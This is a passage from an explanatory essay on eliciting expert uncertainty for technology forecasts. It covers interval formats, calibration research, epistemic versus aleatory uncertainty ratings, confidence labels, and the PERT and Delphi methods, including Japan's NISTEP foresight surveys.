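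B's answers could be 10% before 2030, 40% from 2030 to 2040, 40% from 2040 to 2075, and 10% for later or never. An analyst can read an 80% range from these bins, although B never had to produce one. If the interviewer splits the last bin into "after 2075" and "never", B's answer also shows how likely B thinks it is that the prototype will ever exist, which the three dates don't show.

Haran tested the method in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University. In the first experiment, the same people answered with bins, with 90% ranges, and with separate questions for the 5% and 95% points. Ranges calculated from the bins had significantly higher hit rates than ranges from either of the other methods. Bins still did better in a second experiment, which varied the number of bins and how wide a span they covered.

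That second experiment is important because the interviewer chooses the bins. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might spread the 100% evenly across them, and the interviewer's choice of bins would then determine the spread. A river's length has natural limits, but a list of dates for a prototype could reasonably stop at 2050 or 2150. An interviewer could therefore give different panel members different bins and check how much the answers change.

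### Fixing the range or fixing the probability

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked software developers for ranges of work time at 90%, 75% and 50% confidence. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the ranges were equally wide at all three levels. On a bell curve, a 90% range should be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range.

The developers seem to have given whatever range felt natural and paid little attention to the percentage. Such a range may be well calibrated at 50% but far too narrow at 90%. Budescu and Du (2007) found a similar pattern, with 90% ranges too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. Brown concludes from Teigen and Jørgensen's work that experts should choose their own confidence level, or that the interviewer should ask for one below 90%.

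The interviewer can also name a number of hours and ask how likely the task is to take longer, instead of asking for a range. Winman, Hansson and Juslin tested this approach in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). In two experiments, people were overconfident when they produced ranges, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged the probability that the same ranges contained the answer.

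Some of the difference may be simple arithmetic. Imagine an expert who remembers four similar projects and gives the shortest and the longest as the range. If a fifth project comes from the same population, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the five. In three of those five positions it falls between the remembered extremes, so the range has a 60% chance of containing it. With *n* remembered projects, the chance is

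(n − 1) / (n + 1).

An expert would need to have seen nine comparable projects to give an 80% range and 19 to give a 90% range. Few people who forecast a new technology have seen that many.

Now suppose the interviewer names a range of ten to twenty years and asks how likely the next project is to fall within it. If the expert's memory is a fair sample, the share of remembered projects in that range is correct on average. But it is also very rough, because with four projects it can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Asking for probabilities could therefore remove a consistent error and still leave any single answer far off. Some of the original error may also remain if experts judge ranges they chose themselves. One proposed remedy is to have one expert produce the range and another judge it, since the second expert has less reason to defend the first expert's dates.

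Guidance for practitioners often favours asking for dates. *Uncertainty quantification with experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) recommends asking for a quantity, which here would be a date, at several stated probabilities, typically three. This is partly because some specialists think people find quantities easier to judge than probabilities. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of no experiment designed solely to compare the different things an interviewer can ask for. AI surveys use both fixed years and fixed probabilities, so the choice also affects published forecasts.

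An interviewer who asks for the probability that the prototype will exist by 2040 must also decide whether to ask for upper and lower bounds on that probability. Hanea and colleagues think such bounds have no clear meaning in ordinary probability theory when the event is a one-off. They would still ask for the bounds, because thinking about them may improve the best estimate, but they would use only the best estimate in the calculations. They describe this benefit as a sensible intuition that has not been tested enough.

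### Feedback and rewards

A study of software estimates by Goldenson and Stoddard (2013), which Brown summarises, shows how much people's ranges can change with feedback. Graduate students with industry experience read descriptions of completed projects and estimated the lines of code and the person-years of work. They were supposed to give ranges certain to contain the truth. Only 10% succeeded in the first round. After learning that they had been overconfident, 50% did in the second round, and after more feedback, 70% did in the third.

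Even the last figure is well short of 100%, and people can raise their hit rate just by making every range enormous. They can also hit a target of 80% by giving eight absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones. An *interval score* discourages both tricks by counting width as well as misses. For an 80% range of dates, the usual score is

width in years + 10 × years by which the date misses the range,

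and lower scores are better. If the prototype arrives in 2043, A scores 10 and B scores 45. If it arrives in 2050, A has missed by four years and scores 50, while B still scores 45.

Peeters and Wolk (2015), in *Eliciting interval beliefs*, used an interval scoring rule in an experiment that resembles forecasting a date. Participants predicted when a randomly generated series would end, and gradually learned more about the process behind it. Individuals forecast better when the process had low volatility, and so was more predictable, but forecasts combined across groups were better when volatility was high. These results come from a working draft about an artificial series.

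Rewards can also change how people answer. In one set of experiments, paying participants and asking them about frequencies cut measured overconfidence by about 65%. The experimenters thought people were reluctant to give wide ranges because these tell the listener little. An expert whose reputation depends on sounding informative may feel the same pressure, and a planner could reduce it by saying in advance that a wide range is acceptable.

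*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests a way for people to widen their own 50% ranges, but does not test it. One reader replied that the research points to a psychological problem that no mathematical fix will consistently solve, though some psychological techniques might help a lot.

### Briefings about the world outside the laboratory

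Better questions can't do much to improve an estimate when the expert has left out an important cause of delay. Brown quotes a 1979 warning about people who estimate a cost on the unstated assumption that the design won't change, though they would call a change very likely if asked. An engineer who estimates when a prototype will be ready may similarly assume that funding will continue and permits will arrive on time.

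In a pilot study reported in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) briefed some forecasters on policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's future, to make them consider these factors. These forecasters gave wider ranges than others who received no assistance.

Overconfident forecasters need wider ranges, but widening a range doesn't necessarily improve the forecast. A briefing about things that might go wrong could widen anybody's range, including one that was already wide enough. If a briefing turns a ten-year range into a fifteen-year one, it adds five points to the interval score, where lower is better, so it must reduce the average miss by more than half a year to improve the score. Researchers can check this only once they know the outcomes.

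The pilot supports a larger proposal, in which technical experts and specialists in technology adoption and public policy take turns contributing to a forecast. For the prototype, engineers might first estimate when the battery cell will work. Someone who knows the funding agencies could then explain what might interrupt the programme or speed it up, and the engineers could revise their dates. I expect this exchange to matter more for forecasts of a technology's price or sales than for forecasts of a prototype that one laboratory can build with money it already has.

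### From quiz questions to development events

The length of the Nile is already fixed, but the date of a prototype depends partly on chance events that haven't happened yet. People may misjudge these two kinds of uncertainty in opposite directions. *Wide of the Mark* reports experiments with chance events drawn from known probability distributions, in which people's own distributions were consistently too wide. This conflicts with the view that people always underestimate uncertainty. An interviewer who widened every range by the amount that quiz questions suggest could make some too wide when much of the uncertainty comes from chance that the expert already understands.

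How the expert thinks about the event may also matter. Soll, Palley and colleagues point out in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that most people see a coin flip as one of many possible flips, but could also see it as a unique event. An expert can likewise see the prototype as one of a class of similar machines or as a particular project with its own team and electrolyte.

The feedback that helped the software estimators is also hard to provide for development events. Hanea and colleagues report advice that 20 questions is a reasonable number for one day, and quiz answers can be scored that evening. The results for 20 prototypes might take decades. Even then, 20 results would be too few to judge one expert reliably. If the planner distrusted anyone whose 80% ranges contained 12 or fewer of the 20 dates, the rule would wrongly reject about 3% of well-calibrated experts but accept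 42% of experts whose true hit rate is only 60%. If the projects share a supplier or a source of funding, their delays will tend to coincide, making the test even less reliable.

Scoring early creates a different problem. In 2047, a planner could count A's range as a miss if the prototype still didn't exist, but B's range would have 28 years left. Scoring only the events that had already happened would leave out the slowest projects and make the experts' late dates look too cautious.

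Researchers could learn more by asking the same experts, in different question formats, about milestones whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, and scoring the answers for width and accuracy. More than a hundred commissioned applications have used IDEA, SHELF or Cooke's Classical Model, which are established procedures for expert elicitation. But as of 2021, Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to compare the three procedures properly.

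## Experiments on judged predictability and stated confidence

Better questions might improve B's range of 2030 to 2075, but a planner still wouldn't know whether B thinks research could narrow it. To find out, an interviewer has to ask B how predictable the date is. Psychologists have built scales for rating predictability, and have studied how statements of confidence affect readers.

### Sure, or a good chance

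Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, looked at two years of New York Times articles and found that people tend to say "sure" or "confident" about things they regard as knowable, and "chance" or "likelihood" when they have randomness in mind. Listeners who hear that someone is "80% sure" a colleague will finish on time take it as a judgment about this particular case, whereas they take "an 80% chance" as a judgment about how often such things happen.

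The wording of a question also affects what people base their answers on. Participants gave more weight to a feeling of knowing when they completed "I am __% sure", and more weight to frequencies when they completed "there is a __% chance". If an interviewer asks how sure A is about 2046, A may therefore think only about this project, whereas asking for the chance may lead A to consider similar projects.

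The *Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale* is a more direct measure. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) uses a version with ten statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Some statements are about knowability, such as that the outcome "becomes more predictable with additional knowledge or skills". Others are about chance, such as that it "has an element of randomness". The researchers reverse the scores for the chance statements, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all ten answers. A high average means the person sees the event as mainly knowable.

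The answers fall statistically into two groups, one for knowability and one for randomness, which supports the idea that people distinguish the two. Combining them into one average loses some of this distinction. If half the statements are of each kind, an expert who averages 6 for knowability and 5 for randomness scores 4.5, and so does an expert who averages 3 and 2. Yet the first thinks that research and luck both matter a great deal, while the second thinks that neither matters much. Anyone using the scale for technology forecasts should keep both averages.

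### Knowable events and bolder probabilities

Tannenbaum and colleagues ran four studies to test whether people give more extreme probabilities (further from 50%) for events they see as knowable.

In Study 1, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 first-round games in the 2015 American college tournament, then rated three of those games on the scale. Everyone saw the teams' official rankings, which gave them a shared guide to which team was stronger. Probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each extra point on the seven-point index.

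Study 2 covered more subjects. The researchers had 205 online participants each answer six of twelve questions, on matters ranging from the sizes of oceans to a football match. Across the twelve questions, the average rating and the average extremity had a correlation of 0.91. But people might give bolder answers about oceans simply because one ocean is obviously larger. To allow for this, participants also rated the strength of each option, such as the quality of each team, and the researchers fitted the formula

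odds of X over Y = (strength of X / strength of Y)^k.

The exponent *k* measures how strongly a person's probabilities respond to differences in strength. If X seems twice as strong as Y, a person with a *k* of 1 gives X a 67% chance, and a person with a *k* of 2 gives it 80%. The estimated *k* for the subject people saw as most knowable was 4.3 times the estimate for the subject they saw as least knowable.

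Study 3 used the same subject for both tasks. The 199 participants compared pairs of American cities, judging which had the higher average temperature over the previous year and which was warmer on an arbitrary day of that year. The value of *k* was 2.17 for the yearly averages and 1.53 for single days, so a city that seemed twice as warm as the other would be given an 82% chance of being warmer over the year and a 74% chance on a single day. People were right to be more cautious about single days, because daily weather varies more. Participants whose ratings differed most between the two tasks also tended to show the largest difference in *k*, which is better evidence, although the correlation was only 0.24.

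In Study 4, 100 students first predicted whether an X or an O would appear next on a screen. The researchers told half to look for a pattern and told the other half that the order was random, though both groups saw the same kinds of sequence. All the students then judged which of two cities would be hotter on the coming 1 July. Those told to look for a pattern gave probabilities 2.9 points more extreme, and their *k* was 1.44, compared with 0.97 for the other group.

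| Study and comparison | Knowability rating (1 to 7) | Average distance from 50% | Answers of 0 or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Highest quarter of ratings | 4.97 | 29 points | 16% |
| 1. Lowest quarter of ratings | 2.79 | 18 points | 0% |
| 2. Sizes of oceans | 6.35 | 36 points | 43% |
| 2. Soccer match | 2.40 | 10 points | 2% |
| 3. Yearly average temperature | 4.96 | 30 points | 20% |
| 3. Temperature on one day | 4.35 | 25 points | 7% |
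| 4. Told to find a pattern | 4.38 | 21 points | 2% |
| 4. Told the order was random | 4.28 | 18 points | 1% |

Study 4 is the cleanest test of cause and effect, since the weather questions stayed the same, but it gave the weakest result. The instructions barely changed the overall rating and had a clear effect only on the statements about randomness. The difference in how extreme the probabilities were had a one-sided p-value of 0.035, or about 0.07 on the more usual two-sided test. The link between seeing an event as knowable and giving extreme probabilities looks solid across the four studies, but it is less certain that changing how knowable an event seems will change the probabilities people give.

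A smaller demonstration with 75 fans of professional basketball suggests how an interviewer might make experts more cautious. Fans who read about a single game between Chicago and Detroit gave Chicago a 72% chance of winning on average. Those who read that the teams would meet on three dates gave Chicago a 63% chance for the same game. Asking A to think of the prototype as one of several similar machines might likewise widen A's range.

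### What a belief in knowability does to a date

All these questions had two possible answers, whereas a date distribution covers many years. To apply the result to such distributions, we have to assume that an expert weighs "by 2046" against "later or never" much as a fan weighs one team against another.

On that assumption, *k* has no effect at the median, where the odds are even, but it changes the dates on either side. Suppose A's *k* fell by a third, as it did between the two groups in Study 4. A's probability for 2046 would drop from 90% to about 81%, and the probability for 2036 would rise from 10% to about 19%. The range from 2036 to 2046 would then cover 62% instead of 80%. A's 10% date would fall before 2036, so a planner using that date would have to start earlier, even though A's evidence was the same.

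This probably can't explain the whole difference between A and B. If B's probability rises linearly between 2040 and 2075, B gives 57% for 2046. Raising that to A's 90% would take a *k* about eight times as large, which is more than the 4.3-fold gap between the most and least knowable subjects in Study 2. Most of the difference would have to come from what the two experts know or believe about the prototype.

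Is the bolder expert more accurate? Tannenbaum and colleagues checked three of their studies with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The score can be split into

Brier score = V + C − R,

where V is how variable the outcomes are, C is the calibration error, and R is *resolution*, or how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Someone who gives every evenly matched game 50% is well calibrated but has no resolution.

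People who saw events as more knowable picked the right side about as often as others. They had better resolution but worse calibration, and their overall Brier scores did not differ reliably from those of others. In Study 1, resolution rose from 0.039 in the lowest quarter of knowability ratings to 0.070 in the highest, while calibration error rose from 0.002 to 0.008.

The researchers conclude that the two effects roughly cancelled out, but their averages don't fit that conclusion well. Based on those averages, if outcomes were equally variable, the Brier score should have been 0.025 lower in the highest quarter, but it was 0.022 higher. Some of the gain in resolution may also come from sorting probabilities into ten bins, because spreading the same judgments over more bins can raise measured resolution even if the forecaster has learned nothing new.

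Bolder forecasts score better only if the forecaster is right often enough. Suppose one fan gives 85% to every team they favour and another gives the same teams 70%. These are the median answers above 50% in the highest and lowest quarters of Study 1. The bolder fan gets the better Brier score only if more than 77.5% of those teams win. In all three studies, seeing events as knowable tended to help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Predicting when a new technology will arrive seems closer to the hard questions, so if an expert calls a milestone knowable and gives a narrow range, that range deserves some extra scrutiny.

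Expertise may make this worse. In two of the studies, the link between seeing events as knowable and having a high *k* was stronger among people who felt well informed, though the researchers call this result tentative. They also suggest that people who see an event as knowable may mistake their lack of doubt for evidence that they are right. An engineer who has worked on a battery cell for ten years might easily make this mistake.

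### Can experts give two separate ratings?

Ideally, an interviewer would ask B for two numbers, one for how much of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and one for how much comes from chance. Lob and Frey tested a short measure like this in *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty*, with one item for each type of uncertainty. The knowledge item, for instance, describes uncertainty due to missing information that someone could in principle obtain, and participants rate how far it applies, from "not at all" to "very much".

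The 185 participants read four scenarios, such as whether to invest in a company, and faced four lotteries with real money. The researchers varied how much information was missing and how large a part chance played. The two items performed as well as the longer scale, or better in some conditions. But the two ratings were strongly correlated, and adding either type of uncertainty made people report more of both. *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty* also links learning about the options from experience to lower ratings of both types.

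This is compatible with the two groups of answers on the longer scale, because the two measures ask different questions. On the longer scale, people judge what kind of event they are facing. A trivia question is knowable and not random, and a coin flip is the reverse, so when one score is high, the other tends to be low. On the short measure, people judge how much of each type of uncertainty is present, and someone who finds a situation unclear may mark both high. B could do the same, and the planner would then learn little beyond what B's 45-year range already shows.

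Asking more questions does not guarantee separate answers either. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed six statements about how predictable a computer system seems: two on having seen enough of its behaviour, two on how consistent it is, and two on predictability overall. Among 200 people who rated a made-up program for sorting shapes, the three pairs of statements correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. The researchers conclude that one overall score is usually justified.

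More concrete questions did better in an experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, in which 1,000 online respondents forecast political events and rated the three parts of confidence described earlier: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. For responsiveness, they rated the statement "My answer could change substantially if I studied this subject further." Respondents gave all three parts the same rating only 17% of the time, and the correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.53.

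The differences depended on the question, so they weren't just noise. When respondents forecast whether Hillary Clinton would be elected president, they tended to say that they had unusually reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree. So untrained people can tell these parts of confidence apart, although the experiment doesn't show that their ratings were right.

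Experts should be at least as capable, but none of these studies asked engineers or AI researchers to split the uncertainty in a date. Asking B about particular evidence would probably work better than asking for abstract ratings. B could say which test result would move the 2040 estimate, when that result is due and how far the date might move. If B can't name anything that would move the estimate before the prototype appears, the remaining uncertainty can be treated as chance for planning purposes.

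### How readers use a statement of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran an experiment with 223 national security professionals at the US National War College to study how notes about an expert's confidence affect decisions. Most participants were American military officers, about a third came from civilian agencies, and some were officers from other countries.

Each participant considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue case, the researchers randomly set whether analysts gave a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a compound, whether they had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed minimally or significantly, and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first,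 and whether the action would be hard to defend ethically or politically.

The probability and all three parts of confidence affected the answers. Support for acting depended on the probability, disagreement and responsiveness, while the effect of reliable evidence was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected willingness to delay at least twice as much as it affected any other rating, which is consistent with people waiting in order to learn something.

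Disagreement had a less expected effect, raising support for delay mainly when the analysts didn't expect to change their minds. In that case, participants' average support was 5.01 when the analysts disagreed and 4.31 when they mostly agreed. When the analysts thought their estimate could change, the averages were 5.32 and 5.19, which is no real difference. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible two-step rule, in which people first ask whether waiting will teach them anything and then whether the analysts agree. But waiting teaches people little if nobody's estimate is likely to change. Participants may have doubted the analysts' claim, or hoped that discussion would settle the disagreement. Similarly, a planner who sees five experts disagree about a prototype might wait for them to agree even though no test will settle the disagreement.

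Real decisions involve pressures that a one-paragraph scenario leaves out, so the exact effect sizes shouldn't be taken too seriously. But the experiment shows that experienced officials treat "we disagree" and "we may change our minds" as different information.

### Low confidence does not always mean caution

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) tested labels of high and low confidence in three preregistered experiments. Members of the American public played an electricity grid operator who has to cut power if the wind is likely to exceed 50 miles an hour, because strong winds can push trees into power lines and start fires. Each chart they saw showed a band containing the middle 50% of forecast wind speeds. In the first experiment, with 296 participants, some charts also had a caption giving the forecasters' confidence as high or low.

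Participants earned 5 cents for each correct choice, paid 2 cents for each shut-off and lost 10 cents if they left the power on and the wind crossed the limit. Shutting off the power therefore earned more on average when the chance of crossing was above 35%. The best policy was to leave the power on at a 25% risk and shut it off at 50% or 75%.

A chart with a low-confidence caption made people more likely to cut the power at a 25% risk than a chart with no caption did, and less likely at 50% and 75%. A high-confidence caption made little difference except at 95%, where it slightly increased shut-offs.

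Fygenson and colleagues suggest that the caption made people less certain about what to do. The simplest explanation, that people took "low confidence" to mean that the true risk was closer to even odds, fits the results at 25% and 75%. It doesn't fit the result at 50%, where shut-offs also fell even though the caption should have had no effect. The outcomes followed the risks in the charts, so the changed decisions cost people money. On average, a needless shut-off at 25% cost 2 cents and a missed one at 75% cost 8.

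In two further experiments, with 314 and 312 people, the researchers compared text with icons, colours, blur and transparency, and added a medium level of confidence. The overall pattern was similar. Most of the visual designs worked about as well as text, but participants associated red, yellow and green with danger more strongly than they did the other designs. Participants did not consistently make different decisions when confidence was medium rather than high, so a three-level label may give readers less information than it seems to.

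Professional grid operators might react differently. In earlier work with a similar task, they tolerated much less risk than the public, though the choice of chart affected both groups similarly. Still, an expert who adds "low confidence" to a forecast can't assume that readers will be more careful. If A thinks that 10% by 2036 is too firm, it would be safer to change the probability and explain what might move it further.

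### Checking the ratings against outcomes

People's ratings of how predictable an event is can be wrong, just as their date estimates can. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may not match how predictable events really are. A planner who widens or narrows a range because of such a rating needs evidence that events rated more predictable have smaller forecast errors.

Their Brier scores come close to testing whether judged predictability matches actual predictability, because the participants in Study 1 forecast real games that had not yet been played. Higher knowability ratings went with slightly worse scores in all three studies they checked, but never reliably. However, the analysis compared different people's ratings of the same question. It shows that a fan who thinks a game is knowable doesn't predict that game noticeably better than a fan who thinks it is random.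 It doesn't show whether the events an expert rates as knowable are easier to predict than the events the same expert rates as random, which is what the planner needs to know.

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of a program's predictability matched how well they could predict it. They showed 200 people examples of a simple program labelling restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. People who rated the program as more predictable tended to predict it better. But when the researchers added randomness to the program, predictions got worse and the ratings did not fall. Explaining the program's decisions changed the ratings but not how well people predicted.

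Each noisy version of the program had only 25 participants, so a modest fall in ratings could have gone unnoticed. The participants were also laypeople predicting a machine that was new to them, rather than experts estimating when a technical milestone will be reached. Even so, the result is a reason to worry about using predictability ratings, because people failed to report the randomness that was making their predictions worse.

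Neither study compared experts' ratings with later errors in their forecasts of development events. Researchers could do this by asking a panel to date several dozen short-term milestones and rate how predictable each one is, then measuring how far off each date was. They would also need to check whether the ratings add anything to the experts' own ranges. If B already gives wider ranges for the events B calls random, the planner may learn nothing more from the rating.

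## Project planning and technology surveys that asked for more than a date

Planners began asking experts how uncertain their dates were before such tests had been done. Large engineering projects and national technology surveys have recorded second-order measures since the 1950s, sometimes for hundreds of events at once.

### Three times for every task

In January 1958 the US Navy set up a team to improve planning for the Polaris missile programme. Engineers told the team that the only realistic way to estimate development work was to give a range of times. The Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes the resulting method, PERT. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues presented it in a research journal article, *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959).

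PERT breaks a project into tasks and asks an engineer close to each one for three times:

- The optimistic time, *a*, is one that good luck might come close to, with practically no hope of finishing sooner.
- The most likely time is *m*.
- The pessimistic time, *b*, is one that perhaps one in a hundred similar tasks would need.

The pessimistic time, *b*, was the hardest to define. Engineers were to leave out "acts of God", such as wrecks and unusual strikes, and the failure of a research project that every expert expected to succeed. If the experts were divided, *b* had to allow time for a failure and a fresh start. The team thought it was worth seriously considering a different approach, in which the engineer would estimate the time assuming success and give the probability of success separately.

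The planner then calculates

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6 and standard deviation = (b − a) / 6.

The mean lies a third of the way from the most likely time, *m*, to the midpoint of the range. The team wanted this shift because engineers often put *m* closer to *a* than to *b*, and the team expected tasks to overrun *m* more often than they finished sooner. The formula approximates the mean of a beta distribution, a curve with fixed ends and one peak. The team chose this curve by intuition because it had no data on how long such tasks took. It also made the weights easy to change later.

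Suppose the prototype needs a battery cell, then a safety test, then final assembly, with the following estimates in months.

| Task | a | m | b | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cell | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 1.67 |
| Safety test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Final assembly | 5 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 1.67 |

The means add up to 18 months. If the delays are independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add, which gives the whole project a standard deviation of 2.4 months. If the total time follows a bell curve, the chance of finishing within 20 months is 80%. Someone who just added the three most likely times would promise the prototype in 16 months and have only a 20% chance of delivering it by then.

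These percentages depend heavily on the engineers' ranges being wide enough. In the studies of business and engineering experts that Brown pooled, even ranges that were supposed to be certain to contain the true value did so no more than 70% of the time. If these three ranges were right only 70% of the time, the standard deviation would be nearly three times as large, and the chance of finishing within 20 months would be about 61%.

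The Navy team tried to get honest estimates by asking the people who would do the work. It distrusted the times in plans and contracts, which people had written in haste or under other pressures. Asking about small tasks also helped, because published schedules were rarely detailed enough to influence the answers.

In the team's example project, the last event had a mean of 92 weeks and a variance of 38, so a deadline of 82 weeks had only a 5% chance of being met. The team suggested moving such a deadline to a date with a 25% to 50% chance, which the project would still probably miss. The best date would depend on the costs of being late and of being early, as in the readiness rule, but the team judged this too hard to calculate in the time it had.

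### When every path must finish

PERT's dates are too early when several tasks must all finish before the next can start. The team gave the example of two parallel tasks, each with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of one month. PERT uses only the longest path through a project, so its estimate for completing both is 12 months. But each task has a 50% chance of finishing by then, so the chance that both have finished is 25%. On average, the later one finishes after about 12.5 months.

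For two tasks with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is

μ + σ × √((1 − ρ) / π),

where ρ is the correlation between their times. If the tasks share an early step, a delay there holds up both, which raises ρ and reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.75 the bias is half as large. More tasks make it worse. With five independent tasks, the chance that all have finished after 12 months is 3%, and the average wait is 13.2 months. The Navy team knew about the problem and guessed that its own dates might be a couple of months too early, but the exact calculation was too slow for the computer it wanted to use.

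The bias reverses when the project needs only one of several tasks to succeed. The team briefly considered this case, in which rival approaches run side by side until one works. With two such tasks of 12 months each, the first success comes after about 11.4 months on average. A forecast of when any laboratory in the world will build a prototype is closer to this case, so an expert who considers only the leading laboratory may give a date that is too late.

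### The quartiles of a panel

PERT usually relies on one engineer for each task. RAND researchers developed the Delphi survey for questions on which they wanted many opinions. Gordon and Helmer published the first such study, on scientific and technological breakthroughs, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). According to *Delphi* (2016), researchers have since used the general approach thousands of times.

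Panel members didn't know who else was taking part, so nobody could win an argument through reputation or eloquence. The researchers collected the reasons behind extreme answers and sent them back to the whole panel, giving each reason equal weight. They reported the median date and the *interquartile range*, which covers the middle half of the panel's answers. RAND researchers did not push for unanimity and expected some disagreement to remain after the last round.

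This range measures only disagreement among the experts, but it is easy to misread as the uncertainty of the forecast. If five copies of B each report 2040, the range is zero years wide. For the five As whose medians run from 2034 to 2046, it is six years wide, even though each of them is far more certain than B.

When each panel member gives a single date, the upper quartile is the date by which three quarters of the panel expect even odds, or whatever else they meant by their answer. It doesn't mean the event has a 75% chance of happening by then. To learn how uncertain individual members are, researchers have to ask each of them for quartiles.

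In the RAND study *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971), half of the groups estimated three quartiles for each quantity and the other half gave single values. The two kinds of estimate did not differ significantly, so asking for quartiles provided a measure of spread without clearly helping or harming the groups' answers.

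They also found that a group's disagreement and its rating of its own competence correlated more strongly with accuracy for short-range predictions than for almanac facts. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning of error, even though it doesn't measure individual uncertainty. But a panel dating an event decades away may agree because everyone has read the same few papers.

Another RAND experiment, Thomas Brown's *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting* (1973), had individuals answer in probabilities. Almost all of them could, but the true answers tended to fall in the tails of their distributions, which suggests that their ranges were too narrow.

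### Japan's question about uncertainty

Japan has run national Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971. They show how the questions have changed, and they are large enough to show how a second round affects the answers.

*The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), describes the ninth survey, which covered 832 topics and drew answers from 2,900 experts. Experts rated each topic's importance and chose a period, such as 2016–2020 or 2021–2030, for its technological realization somewhere in the world and for its social realization, when the technology would be in use in Japan. They could also answer "will not be realized" or "don't know". The survey had no question about uncertainty.

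The tenth survey, in 2014, added one. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, describe its 932 topics, which experts rated from "very low" (1) to "very high" (4) on five characteristics. Two of these are second-order questions or close to it:

- *Uncertainty* means that the research involves many elements of chance, so it is necessary to tolerate failure and examine several methods.
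- *Discontinuity* means that the results will not extend what exists today but will be innovative and disrupt markets.

The other three characteristics were importance, Japan's competitiveness and the need to consider ethics. Experts also said that the topic had already been realized, that it would be, that it would not be, or that they didn't know. Those who answered "will be realized" then chose a single year between 2015 and 2050.

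The definition of uncertainty is close to a definition of predictability, but it concerns the research rather than the date. Suppose 50 laboratories are looking for a compound, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding one in any year. Most attempts will fail, so an expert could reasonably rate the uncertainty "very high". Yet the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds within a year is 92%, so the date is fairly predictable. Conversely, a single large reactor might need no alternative methods, while its date depends on a funding decision that nobody can foresee.

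Discontinuity is even less related to predictability. A new battery might disrupt the car market on a date that everyone had predicted. The question about discontinuity is useful for deciding what research to support, which was the purpose of the survey, but the answers shouldn't be used to widen a date range.

The year also has no stated probability, so one expert might give the most likely year and another the year by which they see a 50% chance. Experts who answered "will not be realized" or "don't know" gave no year, so the published median includes only people who expected the topic to be realized. If 40% of a panel doubted that a technology would ever work, the median year alone would not show this.

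When experts saw the first-round results and answered again, 96% of the individual uncertainty ratings stayed the same. The average uncertainty rating moved by at least 0.3 points on only 3% of topics, and the average discontinuity rating did so on 4%. Yokoo and Koshiba conclude that one round is enough for these questions.

Stable ratings are not necessarily accurate, and people may have had little reason to reconsider theirs. The ratings also depended on who answered. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round answers of people who returned for the second round with those of people who didn't. The groups' average uncertainty ratings differed by 0.3 points or more on 16% of topics. Small samples explain much of this. The groups differed by that much on 39% of topics where the smaller group had fewer than ten people, but on only 2% where it had 50 or more. A planner who wants to rank individual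 topics by uncertainty therefore needs a few dozen experts on each.

Yokoo and Koshiba studied convergence and did not compare the uncertainty ratings with the spread of the experts' dates or with later forecast errors. The comparison with forecast errors would be a better test, since many of the topics had forecast dates of 2020 or 2025.

### What changed between rounds

The dates changed much more than the ratings. The table shows the share of topics on which the median or the width of the interquartile range changed by more than a year. The right-hand column includes only people who took part in both rounds, because just 1,933 of the 4,309 first-round respondents returned.

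| Change from first to second round | All respondents | Second-round respondents only |
|---|---|---|
| Technological realization: median later | 22% | 16% |
| Technological realization: median earlier | 6% | 8% |
| Technological realization: range narrower | 41% | 38% |
| Technological realization: range wider | 9% | 6% |
| Social realization: median later | 25% | 17% |
| Social realization: median earlier | 6% | 10% |
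| Social realization: range narrower | 57% | 48% |
| Social realization: range wider | 9% | 9% |

When a median changed, it usually shifted later by two or three years. The ranges narrowed because people with early dates tended to move them later and people with late dates tended to move them earlier.

Surprisingly few people caused this. Experts left 85% of their technological dates and 82% of their social dates unchanged, and they moved only 11% of the technological dates and 13% of the social dates closer to the most common answer. So few changes could matter partly because the answers clustered on round years. In the first round, the median technological date was exactly 2020 or 2025 for about two thirds of the topics. When many answers are 2020, 2025 or 2030, one or two people changing their minds can move a quartile by five years. Rounding, as well as agreement about the technology,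 probably helped make interquartile ranges of about five years especially common in the second round.

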